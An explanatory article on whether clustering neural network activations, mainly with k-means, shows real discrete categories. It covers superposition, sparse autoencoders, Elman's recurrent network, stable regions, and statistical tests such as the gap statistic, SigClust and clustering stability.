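# Whether clustering of network activations can reveal discrete categories in neural representations

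## Activations, features and the k-means algorithm

Clustering methods sort data points into groups so that points in the same group lie close together and points in different groups lie further apart. In interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, researchers apply these methods to the numbers a network computes while processing an input. The groups often match something a person recognises, such as nouns, place names or the days of the week, and researchers then tend to read them as categories that the network itself uses. Sometimes that reading is correct, but at other times the numbers vary smoothly and the clustering method creates the borders between groups. Telling these cases apart requires an observation that would come out differently if the categories were not there.

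### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network consists of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes on the result. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an activation, and its d numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and compute an activation for each token at each layer. The version of GPT-2 in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 12,000 points. Researchers often pick one layer and run a large amount of text through the model. The corpus in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) contained 10 million tokens, which yields 10 million points for each layer studied.

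Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLPs, which process each token on its own, both read from the stream and add their results back into it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel, and course notes from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credit the idea to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A residual-stream activation is therefore a sum of everything the earlier layers have added. The token's identity, its grammatical role, its position and the topic of the passage may all affect where the activation lies, and a clustering method receives only the sum.

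### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, also treat features as directions, but they weigh three candidate definitions of a feature and warn against settling on one too early. In their notation, if features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature. A familiar example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A point can sit anywhere along a direction, whereas it is either in a cluster or not, so the field's standard description of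 features as directions does not by itself imply any categories.

A 768-dimensional activation could hold at most 768 features if every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others. Superposition is the idea that networks store more features than that by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This causes interference, since measuring one feature picks up a little of the others. Elhage and colleagues found in small trained networks that the benefit outweighs the interference when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a minimal case in which two independent features, each active with probability p, share a single dimension through the code h = f₁ − f₂. A readout is any rule that turns an activation into a label or number. One that treats positive values of h as the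 first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both features are active. At p = 0.05 it accounts for about 95% of each feature's variance, whereas the best linear readout never accounts for more than half.

Researchers usually separate such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rebuilds each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it computes coefficients z = σ(Uh + b), where σ sets most of them to zero, and then a reconstruction ĥ = Dz + c, where the columns of D are the dictionary directions. Training reduces the squared error between h and ĥ while keeping z sparse. For example, a dictionary for the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small research model, has 32,768 entries. Researchers call the entries latents because they still have to establish whether each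 one corresponds to a feature of the network. Several latents are usually active on one token, whereas clustering, as *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) points out, puts each item in exactly one group.

### How k-means works

Researchers in several fields discovered k-means independently in the 1950s and 1960s. Jain (2009), in *Data clustering*, attributes its lasting popularity to its simplicity, efficiency and empirical success. The analyst supplies the data and the number of clusters, k.

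1. Choose k starting centroids, for instance k data points picked at random.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no point changes group.

The quantity that this procedure reduces is the total squared distance of points to the centroid of their own group,

J = Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖²,

where the inner sum runs over the points x in group j and μⱼ is the mean of that group. Step 2 cannot raise J, because each point moves only to a closer centroid. Step 3 cannot raise it either, because the mean is the spot from which the summed squared distance to a set of points is smallest. The procedure therefore settles, though not always on the best answer. Finding the true minimum is NP-hard even for two groups, so analysts run the algorithm from several starting positions and keep the result with the lowest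 J.

A small example has six points on a line, at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, with k = 2 and poorly placed starting centroids at 0 and 1. In the first round, the point at 0 is assigned to the first centroid and the other five to the second, which moves to their mean, 7.2. The points at 1 and 2 are now closer to the first centroid, so they switch to it. The centroids move to 1 and 11, no assignments change in the next round, and the algorithm stops with J = 4.

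Explained variance puts J on a scale that allows comparison between data sets. It is the share of the data's total squared spread that survives when a reconstruction replaces each point:

explained variance = 1 − Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖².

Here x̄ is the mean of all the data and x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of point i, which is the centroid of its group for k-means and ĥ for an SAE. The six points' squared distances from their mean sum to 154, so two centroids explain 1 − 4/154, or 97.4%, of the variance. With k = 3, the best solution splits one of the two obvious groups into a pair and a single point. J falls to 2.5 and explained variance rises to 98.4%, although there is no third group. With k = 6, each point is its own centroid and explained variance is 100%.

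The best attainable explained variance never falls as k grows, so a high value is not evidence that k is right. Statisticians have proposed many criteria for choosing k, but none is conclusive. Jain drew data from six overlapping Gaussian clouds, fitted mixtures with two, five and six components, and judged each fit reasonable. He writes that, in practice, people run k-means for several values of k and let a domain expert pick the grouping that looks most meaningful. The algorithm returns k groups even when the data contain no distinct groups.

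K-means also fixes the shape of the groups in advance. The border between two neighbouring groups is the flat surface halfway between their centroids, whether it passes through empty space or through the densest part of the data. Two points that are very close together get different labels if the border runs between them, and the labels don't record how far each point is from the border.

### What goes into the algorithm

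Researchers use the word "clustering" for analyses of different objects. Recording a layer of d units on n inputs gives a table with n rows and d columns. Clustering the rows groups inputs, so these are the clusters that can be read as categories of inputs, and they support statements such as "the network treats these tokens alike". Clustering the columns groups units by how they respond across inputs, and bears on whether the network has specialised parts. Researchers can also cluster learned feature directions, such as the columns of an SAE's dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE, trained by Braun and colleagues in 2024, with 593 latents crowded around a single direction of high variance. Disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. A tight cluster of learned directions can therefore reflect where the variance lies without showing much about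 what the model uses. Findings about one of these objects do not carry over to the others. For example, a network could have sharply separate groups of units and still place its inputs along a continuum.

Before clustering activations, analysts commonly subtract the mean of the data and scale every vector to length one. They scale the vectors because k-means uses squared distances, so a few very long vectors can end up with centroids of their own. The squared distance between two vectors of length one is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so after scaling only direction matters, which fits the view of features as directions. Without scaling, subtracting the mean would make no difference to k-means, since it shifts points and centroids together. It matters before scaling because activations often share a large common offset and would otherwise all point in nearly the same direction.

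These steps can change which clusters k-means finds. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, dividing each by its length sends every positive point to 1 and every negative point to −1. This turns a continuous range into two perfect clusters before k-means starts. In hundreds of dimensions, the other coordinates weaken the effect but don't remove it. The weighting of coordinates matters just as much. Jain describes an analysis of 16 animals with 13 yes-or-no attributes, in which the animals fell into mammals and birds when appearance was weighted heavily, and into predators and non-predators when activity was. He regards both groupings as equally valid.

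### Elman's nouns and verbs

Researchers were clustering activations to find categories decades before the transformer. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time along with a copy of its own previous hidden state. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 by filling templates such as human noun, eating verb, food noun. Each word was encoded as a string of 31 digits with a single 1 in it, so every pair of words was equally dissimilar. The network had 150 hidden units and was trained only to predict the next word, without part-of-speech labels.

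After training, Elman recorded the hidden activations for the whole stream of about 27,500 words, averaged them for each of the 29 distinct words, and applied hierarchical clustering to the averages. Unlike k-means, this method builds a tree in which similar items join low down and their groups join higher up. The tree had one large branch of verbs and one of nouns. The verbs were divided by whether they take a direct object always, sometimes or never. The nouns were divided into animate and inanimate, with humans separate from animals and breakable things separate from food.

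Part of this could have arisen without any learning. Elman reports a warning from Tony Plate that the hidden state depends on the preceding words, and that words of the same class follow similar words. Averaging over contexts would then make nouns resemble nouns even in an untrained network. To check this, Elman clustered the individual activations instead of the averages. The upper part of the tree stayed the same, and no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. This removes the averaging, but words of one class still share their contexts. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would isolate the effect of training, but the paper does not include that comparison. In another experiment, Elman froze the network and replaced "man" throughout with an invented word, "zog", whose input pattern the network had never received. "Zog" took the place in the tree that "man" had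 held. Since the network had learned nothing about "zog", its position must have come from the surrounding words.

There are also good theoretical reasons to expect learning to produce some grouping. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, exactly solved the training of a simplified network that has no nonlinearities and learns to predict the properties of items, for example that a canary can fly. Training gives the network an internal axis for each major distinction in the data, such as animal versus plant, and places each item on that axis according to the properties it shares with others. The network learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the data. Positions on an axis are graded, so typical birds and typical fish sit at opposite ends of the bird–fish axis, and a rose lies near the middle.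 When Saxe and colleagues hid three disjoint categories in noisy data on 1,000 items, however, the same kind of network separated the items into three clusters. The same learning process can therefore produce graded positions or distinct clusters, depending on the data.

Activations can carry more than the categories of a discrete source. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained an Elman network on strings from a finite-state grammar. The network could learn to recognise the grammar perfectly, and cluster analysis showed that its hidden activations also carried information useful for prediction about the whole path through the grammar.

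Elman called the hierarchy in his tree "soft", with some categories very far apart and others having less distinct boundaries and marginal members. Nouns and verbs would end up on separate branches if their activations formed two tight clumps with empty space between them, but they could also do so if the activations filled a continuous range from typical nouns to typical verbs. The order of the branches depends on which points are closer together, and it can be the same in both cases.

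## Four meanings of "discrete category"

People who speak of noun and verb "categories" in Elman's network may mean either separate clumps or parts of a continuous range. Statisticians have the same difficulty. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, writes that the field has no agreed definition of a cluster, and he asks researchers to state which kind they are looking for. In work on neural networks, people often run four claims together:

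1. Gaps in occupancy: activations from natural inputs crowd into separate regions, with few or none in between.
2. A discrete source: the thing that the network represents takes a finite number of values, like the face of a die.
3. Discrete use: later layers treat all points in a region alike and switch to different behaviour at its border.
4. Readable groups: a person or a language model can look at the members of a cluster and name what they share.

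Only discrete use concerns what the network does with an activation. Each of the four can hold while the others fail.

### A two-valued variable with no gap

Statistics teachers often use human height to illustrate a distribution with two humps, one for women and one for men. In *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002) checked this against US survey data for people in their twenties. Men averaged 69.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.92, and women 64.1 inches with a standard deviation of 2.75. An equal mixture of two normal distributions with these values has only one hump.

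The general condition is simplest when both groups are equally large and have the same standard deviation σ. By symmetry, the midpoint between the two means is either the top of a single hump or the bottom of a dip. At distance t from its mean, the curvature of a normal density has the sign of t²/σ² − 1, so the curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of the mean and upwards beyond that. The midpoint lies at distance |μ₁ − μ₂|/2 from each mean. Both curves bend upwards there, and so create a dip, only if

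|μ₁ − μ₂| > 2σ.

At a distance of exactly 2σ there is no dip, yet a readout that splits the data at the midpoint still puts 84% of the points in the right group. A later layer could therefore use this variable well even though there is no gap between its two values. Beyond 2σ the dip deepens slowly, reaching 36% at about 3σ. If one group makes up 30% of the data, a dip appears only beyond about 2.7σ, so rare categories are harder to detect this way.

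In activation space, the same condition applies along the line that joins the two means. The other directions don't help create a gap, but they add a lot to the distances between points. If the spread is σ in each of 768 dimensions, two typical points from the same group lie about 39.2σ apart, and two from groups whose means differ by 3σ lie about 39.3σ apart. A gap that is clear along the line between the means therefore barely affects the distances between individual points.

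Extra peaks can also appear without a second group. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a photograph, published in 1914, of 175 male students lined up by height, which shows two peaks. They attribute this to sampling variability. In another class, the self-reported heights of 77 men had a spike at six feet, apparently because some slightly shorter men had rounded up.

### Sampled values, beliefs and colour words

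Gaps between clusters can come from the choice of inputs. If a researcher fills a template such as "It is … degrees outside" with seven widely spaced temperatures, the activations may well form seven clusters, although temperature is continuous. Prompts with temperatures in between would show whether the gaps remain. Drawing a smooth curve through the seven clusters wouldn't prove that the representation is continuous. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) points out that interpolation alone determines where such a curve runs between the observed points. The paper studies weekdays and cautions that a concept with only seven values may be especially likely to look discrete. Natural text has a similar bias, since people write "20 degrees" far more often than "21.3 degrees".

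A discrete source can also produce a continuous representation. For example, a network that has to infer a hidden yes-or-no state from incomplete evidence does best by tracking the probability of that state, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

Colour words are a harder case, because the spectrum is continuous but the vocabulary divides it into "blue", "green" and so on. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied several such concepts, and one of their tasks was to name a colour from its hex code, a string that specifies it numerically. When they moved activations gradually from the centre of one group to the centre of the next, the model's outputs changed smoothly and predictably. People can easily label the groups, but this result counts against discrete use. A test of discrete use should measure the probability of each word,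 because a researcher who recorded only the most probable word would see an abrupt switch from "blue" to "green" even if the two probabilities changed gradually.

### Regions that later layers treat alike

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested for discrete use by moving an activation in small steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another. They recorded the activations A and B after the first layer, at the last token of two prompts that differ only in that token. They replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the result had moved from the original.

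One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in". The result hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, which shows that training produces the flat regions. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured such plateaus in Gemma-2-9B (*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, 2026).

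Prompts with similar meanings, such as two that end in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", also gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues infer that both prompts lie in the same stable region. These lines are weaker evidence, because a model that responded gradually to the difference between the prompts would produce them too. The curves plot each change as a fraction of the total change, so their shape alone doesn't show whether the total was small.

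Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, looked for the source of the jumps in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed at their average over all the steps, but holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. The plateaus became flatter and the jump sharper with each additional layer, which suggests that many layers each contribute a little.

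Later layers can respond abruptly at a border even if the activations from ordinary text leave no gap there. The intermediate activations are artificial, so the experiment shows how later layers would respond to a point near the border, but not whether ordinary text ever produces one. For example, a network could place numbers evenly along a line while its later layers switch abruptly at 50. Conversely, computer code and prose could form two separate clumps while the later layers depend only on a quantity that varies smoothly across both.

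### The polytope lens

Many networks use neurons that output zero below a threshold. Each of these neurons divides its layer's input space with a flat border and is active on only one side. Together, the neurons of one or more layers cut the space into flat-sided cells called polytopes, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons that can occur. Within a cell, those layers compute a single linear function plus a constant. The polytope lens, proposed in 2022, describes networks in terms of these cells and treats groups of neighbouring cells as the units of meaning.

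The polytopes have exact borders, but that does not make them categories in any of the four senses. A network with random weights has them too. Crossing one border switches a single neuron on or off, and the output does not jump there. Janiak and colleagues found that moving between two dissimilar prompts typically crosses only one border between stable regions, but changes the sign of hundreds or thousands of neurons' gates. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that polytope borders are more densely packed where the output jumps between stable regions, so the jump may be the combined effect of many small changes.

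Proponents of the lens also used clustering to argue for it. They applied HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and can leave other points unassigned, to activations from GPT-2 and an image classifier. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as strings of DNA or a particular emotional state, whereas single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

Networks compute roughly smooth functions, so they treat nearby activations similarly, and nearby activations tend to have similar meanings. For this reason, the proponents expected any algorithm that groups sufficiently close points to give readable clusters. The same reasoning applies to pieces cut from a continuous range, so readable clusters alone don't show that there are gaps or a discrete source.

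More recent results fit this explanation. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) ran HDBSCAN on 100,000 tokens at every layer of nine language models, after compressing the activations to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together. The median share of tokens assigned to a cluster was only 45%, and the median separation score was 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yet when a language model labelled the clusters from two of the models, it classed over 90% as semantic or syntactic, although "mixed" and "unclear" were also options. Even the modest separation calls for some caution because it was measured on the compressed data, and the clusters looked best in the early layers, where compression distorted distances most.

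Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of two language models into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 overlapping regions. Human and automated labellers could answer "no pattern" but rarely did. Neighbouring regions often covered parts of a broader topic such as emotions. If such different numbers of regions all produce readable groups, we can't use readability to determine how many categories there are. The groups may still be useful for what Hennig calls constructive aims, where the analyst divides data for a practical purpose and doesn't need the divisions to match real differences.

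### Categories and composition

"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" also criticizes its own method because clustering puts each activation in a single group, and so cannot separate the features in a region that represents a combination of several.

*Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes* (Broderick, Jordan and Pitman, 2012) formally distinguishes partitions from feature allocations. A partition places every item in exactly one block, as in {1, 3, 4}, {2}, {5, 6}. A feature allocation lets an item belong to any finite number of blocks, including none, as in {2, 3}, {2, 4, 6}, {3}, {3}. Partitions are therefore a special case of feature allocations.

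Suppose a network represents "red" by adding a vector r to the activation and "square" by adding a vector s. Inputs can have either property, both or neither, so the activations lie at 0, r, s and r + s. K-means with k = 4 finds these four points and explains 100% of the variance. The gaps are real and both properties are discrete, but a partition can't easily express that an input is both red and square. If the red squares go into the "red" group, the label omits their shape. If they get their own group, the label doesn't show what they share with other red things or other squares. Ten independent yes-or-no properties would need 1,024 groups but only ten directions. If the properties vary in strength, the points can fill the space between the four corners, leaving no gaps even though each activation is still a sum of multiples of r and s.

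The alternative is a network that has a separate category for each combination. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares the two designs using coloured shapes. In the first, each neuron responds to one pair of colour and shape. In the second, some neurons represent colours and others represent shapes. A linear readout can detect "red" in both, because in the first design it can add up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on. A successful readout for "red" is therefore no evidence that the network has a separate feature for it. However, only the first design lets a later neuron respond, in one linear step, to black circles and white triangles while ignoring white circles and black triangles.

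A better test is to hold out one combination, such as red squares. If the representation is compositional, red squares should lie near the mean for red circles, plus the mean for blue squares, minus the mean for blue circles. If each color-shape pair were an unrelated category, we would have no reason to expect red squares there.

In a related example, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used steering on language models, which means changing an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. Pushing activations along a direction for low wealth led to text about poverty, and pushing them along a gender direction led to feminine wording. Pushing along both at once produced text with both properties.

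The same experiments show that composition can coexist with stable regions. Small pushes had little effect. After adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each direction, a push that mixed two feature directions had to go slightly further to leave the stable region than a push along one of them. The difference was roughly 5% for an even mixture, based on fitted curves. Random directions showed almost no difference, which suggests that the model is specially sensitive to the feature directions, though the effect is small.

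A description can also combine regions and directions. Shafran and colleagues describe an activation by the region it falls in and its continuous position within that region. For example, one region might cover films, with directions inside it that distinguish genres.

| Observation | Claim it bears on | Expected result if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Density of natural activations along the line between two cluster means | Gaps in occupancy | No dip between the means |
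| Activations for inputs with values between those first sampled | Whether gaps come from the choice of inputs | The gaps remain |
| How the data arise, known independently of the activations | Discrete source | The variable can take values in between |
| Output probabilities as an activation moves from one cluster to another | Discrete use | Steady change, without plateaus or a jump |
| Labels from people or a language model, with "no pattern" as an option | Readable groups | Labellers often choose "no pattern" |
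| Position of a held-back combination of two known properties | Composition | It lies away from the position that addition predicts |

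## What k-means returns when there are no categories

Some data without categories are simple enough that we can work out by hand what k-means does with them. Suppose activations vary along a single direction and fill it evenly from 0 to 1, with no gap anywhere. K-means cuts this interval into k pieces of equal length and places a centroid in the middle of each. Points that evenly fill a length L have variance L²/12, so the whole interval has variance 1/12 and each piece has 1/(12k²). The centroids therefore explain

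1 − 1/k²

of the variance. That is 75% for k = 2, 89% for k = 3 and 99% for k = 10. K-means cuts up two-dimensional shapes, such as a filled triangle, just as readily.

With two clusters, k-means splits a one-dimensional normal distribution at its mean and places the centroids σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ, to either side, where σ is the standard deviation. The two clusters explain 2/π of the variance, about 64%, and ten clusters explain 98%.

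K-means doesn't necessarily explain more variance when the data contain real groups. If the data are an equal mixture of two normal distributions whose means lie 2σ apart, k-means with k = 2 explains 68% of the variance. At 3σ, the density midway between the means is 36% below its peaks, but k-means still explains only 74.7%, slightly less than on the evenly filled interval.

### The limit in many dimensions

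High scores are easy to reach in one dimension because a few pieces cover the whole range. A square needs more pieces for the same score. Cutting each side in half gives four smaller squares, which together explain 75% of the variance. A D-dimensional cube needs 2^D pieces to reach 75%. Pieces of other shapes do a little better, but *Random projection trees for vector quantization* (2008) gives k^(−2/D) as the general rate at which the error of the best k centroids shrinks. *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) fitted power laws of this kind to several datasets, with k between 5 and 1,000, and the fits were close.

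Rate–distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, turns this into a strict limit for Gaussian data. The index of one cluster out of k carries at most log₂ k bits. If a Gaussian cloud has the same variance in all d directions, no code with that many bits can leave less than 2^(−2 log₂ k / d) of the variance unexplained. For 4,096 clusters, or 12 bits, in 512 dimensions, the explained variance is at most

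1 − 2^(−24/512) ≈ 3.2%.

The limit applies to points that were not used to place the centroids. The score can be much higher on the points used for fitting. For example, if we divide 40,960 points from this cloud into 4,096 random groups of 10, the group means explain about 10% of the variance, because each point contributes a tenth of its group's mean. K-means would explain more, because it chooses groups to increase explained variance. We should therefore compute explained variance on activations that were not used for fitting.

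Scores like the 72–87% that Heimersheim reports for clusters in language models are far above this limit, so those activations can't form a round Gaussian cloud. They could still form a continuous cloud of another shape. For example, if a Gaussian cloud in 512 dimensions has 90% of its variance in a single direction, cutting that direction into ten pieces explains 88% of the total variance. A high score shows that the data have few effective dimensions or very unequal variances, and neither requires clusters.

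A low score doesn't rule clusters out either. Two groups 3σ apart in 512 dimensions still have the same dip in density between them, but k = 2 explains only 0.5% of the variance because nearly all of it is in the other 511 directions.

| Data | Separate groups? | k | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled interval | No | 2 | 75% |
| One-dimensional normal distribution | No | 2 | 64% |
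| Two normal groups, 2σ apart | Yes, but without a dip | 2 | 68% |
| Two normal groups, 3σ apart | Yes, with a 36% dip | 2 | 75% |
| The same two groups in 512 dimensions | Yes, with a 36% dip | 2 | 0.5% |
| Round Gaussian cloud in 512 dimensions | No | 4,096 | At most 3.2% |

### Silhouette, gap statistic and SigClust

Statisticians have developed several tests intended to improve on explained variance. The tests differ mainly in their null model, which defines what data without clusters looks like.

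The silhouette measures how much closer a point is to its own cluster than to the next one. If a is the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b). It ranges from −1 to 1, and analysts usually report the average over all points. It has no null model, so a value means little without a comparison. With k = 2, the evenly filled interval has an average silhouette of 0.63 despite having no categories, and a common rule of thumb takes values above 0.5 as a sign of reasonable structure. In many dimensions, the silhouette can also be close to zero when there are real groups. Two groups 3σ apart in 768 dimensions have a silhouette of only about 0.003, because distances within and between the groups are nearly equal.

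The gap statistic does include a null model. It compares J, the squared distance that k-means leaves, with the J that k-means leaves on points scattered evenly over a box around the data:

Gap(k) = average of log J on the scattered points − log J on the data.

The analyst picks the smallest k at which the gap stops growing, allowing for sampling error. This works for the one-dimensional normal distribution. Going from one cluster to two removes 64% of its variance but 75% of the variance of evenly scattered points, so the gap shrinks and the analyst correctly settles on one cluster. The method fails for points spread evenly around a ring. The box around the ring is a filled square, and dividing the ring into four arcs leaves 19% of its variance, while dividing the square into four smaller squares leaves 25%. As k increases, the error falls roughly as 1/k² on the ring but only as 1/k on the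 square. The gap grows because the ring has fewer dimensions than the square, so with enough data the method gives several clusters for a ring that has none.

SigClust, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, uses a null model that fits the data more closely. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) describes the procedure:

1. Run k-means with k = 2 and compute the cluster index, which is the share of variance left unexplained.
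2. Fit a single Gaussian to the data, with its own variance in each direction.
3. Simulate hundreds or thousands of datasets from that Gaussian and compute the cluster index of each.
4. Take as the p-value the share of simulated datasets with a lower index than the real data.

An elongated cloud therefore doesn't count as clustered just because it is elongated. But the test needs good estimates of the variances, which are hard to get with many dimensions and few points. According to *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015), the original version could find clusters far too often when one direction had a relatively large variance, and a later version greatly improved on it.

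Even with perfect estimates, SigClust tests only whether the data come from one Gaussian. *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) states this and recommends using the test together with diagnostics. The evenly filled interval, for example, has no gap, but its cluster index is 0.25, compared with about 0.36 for a normal distribution, so a large enough sample from it yields a highly significant result.

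### Looking for gaps in density

The dip test tests for a gap directly, but only in one dimension. The dip is the largest difference between the data's cumulative distribution and the closest cumulative distribution whose density has a single peak. To get a p-value, the analyst compares the dip with those of samples from a uniform distribution, which has no clusters but is hard to distinguish from a distribution with two peaks. The test therefore correctly treats the evenly filled interval as unclustered.

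Activations have hundreds of dimensions, so an analyst has to choose a direction to project them onto before applying the dip test. Projecting onto the line through two k-means centroids, an obvious choice, can create the gap that the test then detects. Given 500 activations of 768 numbers each and any division of them into two groups, even a random one, we can almost always find a direction that puts one group exactly at 0 and the other exactly at 1. An analyst can avoid this problem by choosing the direction using one part of the data and running the test on the rest. The test can still miss real groups that are too close together to produce a dip in the distribution.

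HDBSCAN, which Specht and colleagues used on nine language models, works in any number of dimensions. It measures how crowded the area around a point is by the distance to the point's m-th nearest neighbour, where the analyst chooses m. It then links nearby points in crowded regions and gradually tightens the conditions for a link, so that large groups break into smaller ones. It keeps the groups that hold together over a wide range of conditions and labels the remaining points as noise. Because it follows chains of neighbours, it can keep a curved or elongated group whole where k-means would split it.

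HDBSCAN is more informative than k-means because it can label points as noise. However, it has no built-in null model, and the usual Python version does not return a single cluster unless the analyst allows it, so random clumps in a sample can appear as clusters. HDBSCAN may also label real groups as noise when the data have many dimensions, because nearly equal distances make dense and sparse regions hard to distinguish. Running it with the same settings on a matching Gaussian cloud would show how many clusters and how much noise to expect by chance.

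### Why stability is not proof

Another common check is to repeat the clustering on different samples and see whether the same groups reappear. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) defines instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two samples. To compute this distance for k-means, one assigns every point in both samples to its nearest centroid in each clustering, matches the cluster numbers as well as possible, and counts the points whose two labels still differ. The idea is that a wrong k forces the algorithm to split or merge real clusters arbitrarily, in ways that vary from sample to sample.

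Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, proved that this reasoning fails for an idealised k-means that always finds the lowest J. As the sample grows, J comes to depend only on the distribution the data come from. If that distribution has a single best set of k clusters, k-means finds nearly the same clusters in every large sample, whether or not they are real. For every k, the evenly filled interval has exactly one best division, so k-means is stable on it.

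With k = 2, k-means divides an elongated Gaussian cloud in many dimensions across its longest axis, and it finds the same cut in each large sample. If the cloud is round, a cut in any direction is equally good, so the result varies from sample to sample. Stability therefore distinguishes an elongated cloud from a round one, although neither contains clusters.

Ben-David and colleagues also give an example with two real groups, in which points evenly fill the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. With k = 3, k-means has to split one of the groups. Splitting either is equally good, so the result is unstable, as the proponents of stability would expect. But if one group has slightly more points, splitting that group becomes the single best solution, and k-means is stable even though the number of clusters is wrong.

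The theorem assumes that k-means finds the best solution, but in practice it often stops at a worse one. Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg (2009) studied this case in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*. If the data consist of well-separated clusters and k is too large, the result depends on which cluster happens to receive the extra starting centroid. With two well-separated normal groups and k = 3, k-means splits one group in about half of runs and the other group in the rest. The paper concludes that stability often picks the true k, provided that well-separated clusters exist and the starting centroids are suitable. Because this conclusion assumes that clusters exist, it can help someone count them but can't establish that there are any. von Luxburg adds that the results hold for around 10 clusters rather than around 100, so they offer little support for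 analyses of language models that use thousands of clusters.

Instability also tends to rise with k on data without clusters, so some researchers divide it by the instability on a reference dataset. They can make the reference by shuffling each coordinate separately across the data points, which removes the correlations between coordinates along with any clusters. For example, shuffling turns a Gaussian cloud stretched along the diagonal of two coordinates into a round one. The original has a single best cut and the reference does not, so the original looks stable by comparison. A Gaussian reference with the same correlations would avoid this error.

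Instability is stronger evidence against categories than stability is for them. Groups that change completely from one sample to the next can't be fixed categories of the network, at least not at that k.

### Testing clusters on the data that defined them

Researchers often check clusters by testing whether the cluster means differ significantly. This is circular, because k-means chooses groups whose means are far apart. If we split 100 points from a single normal distribution at the mean, the two halves have means about 1.6σ apart and a standard deviation of only 0.6σ each. A standard t-test gives a t statistic of about 13, when 2 is usually enough for significance.

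Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found the same problem in simulations. They generated 2,000 datasets of 100 points from a single round Gaussian, divided each into three clusters, and compared the means of two of them. The classical test gave extremely small p-values far too often. The problem is common in biology, where researchers cluster cells by gene activity and then test for differences between the supposed cell types. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) shows that testing one coordinate at a time doesn't avoid the problem. Looking for the neurons that respond most differently to two clusters of activations has the same flaw.

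Splitting the data does not solve the problem either, as Gao and colleagues show. In this approach, one clusters the first half, assigns the points in the second half to those clusters, and tests only the second half. In the example above, 100 new points would again fall on either side of the border, and the two groups' means would again differ by 1.6σ. This happens because each new point's position still determines which group it joins, even though the new points were not used to set the border.

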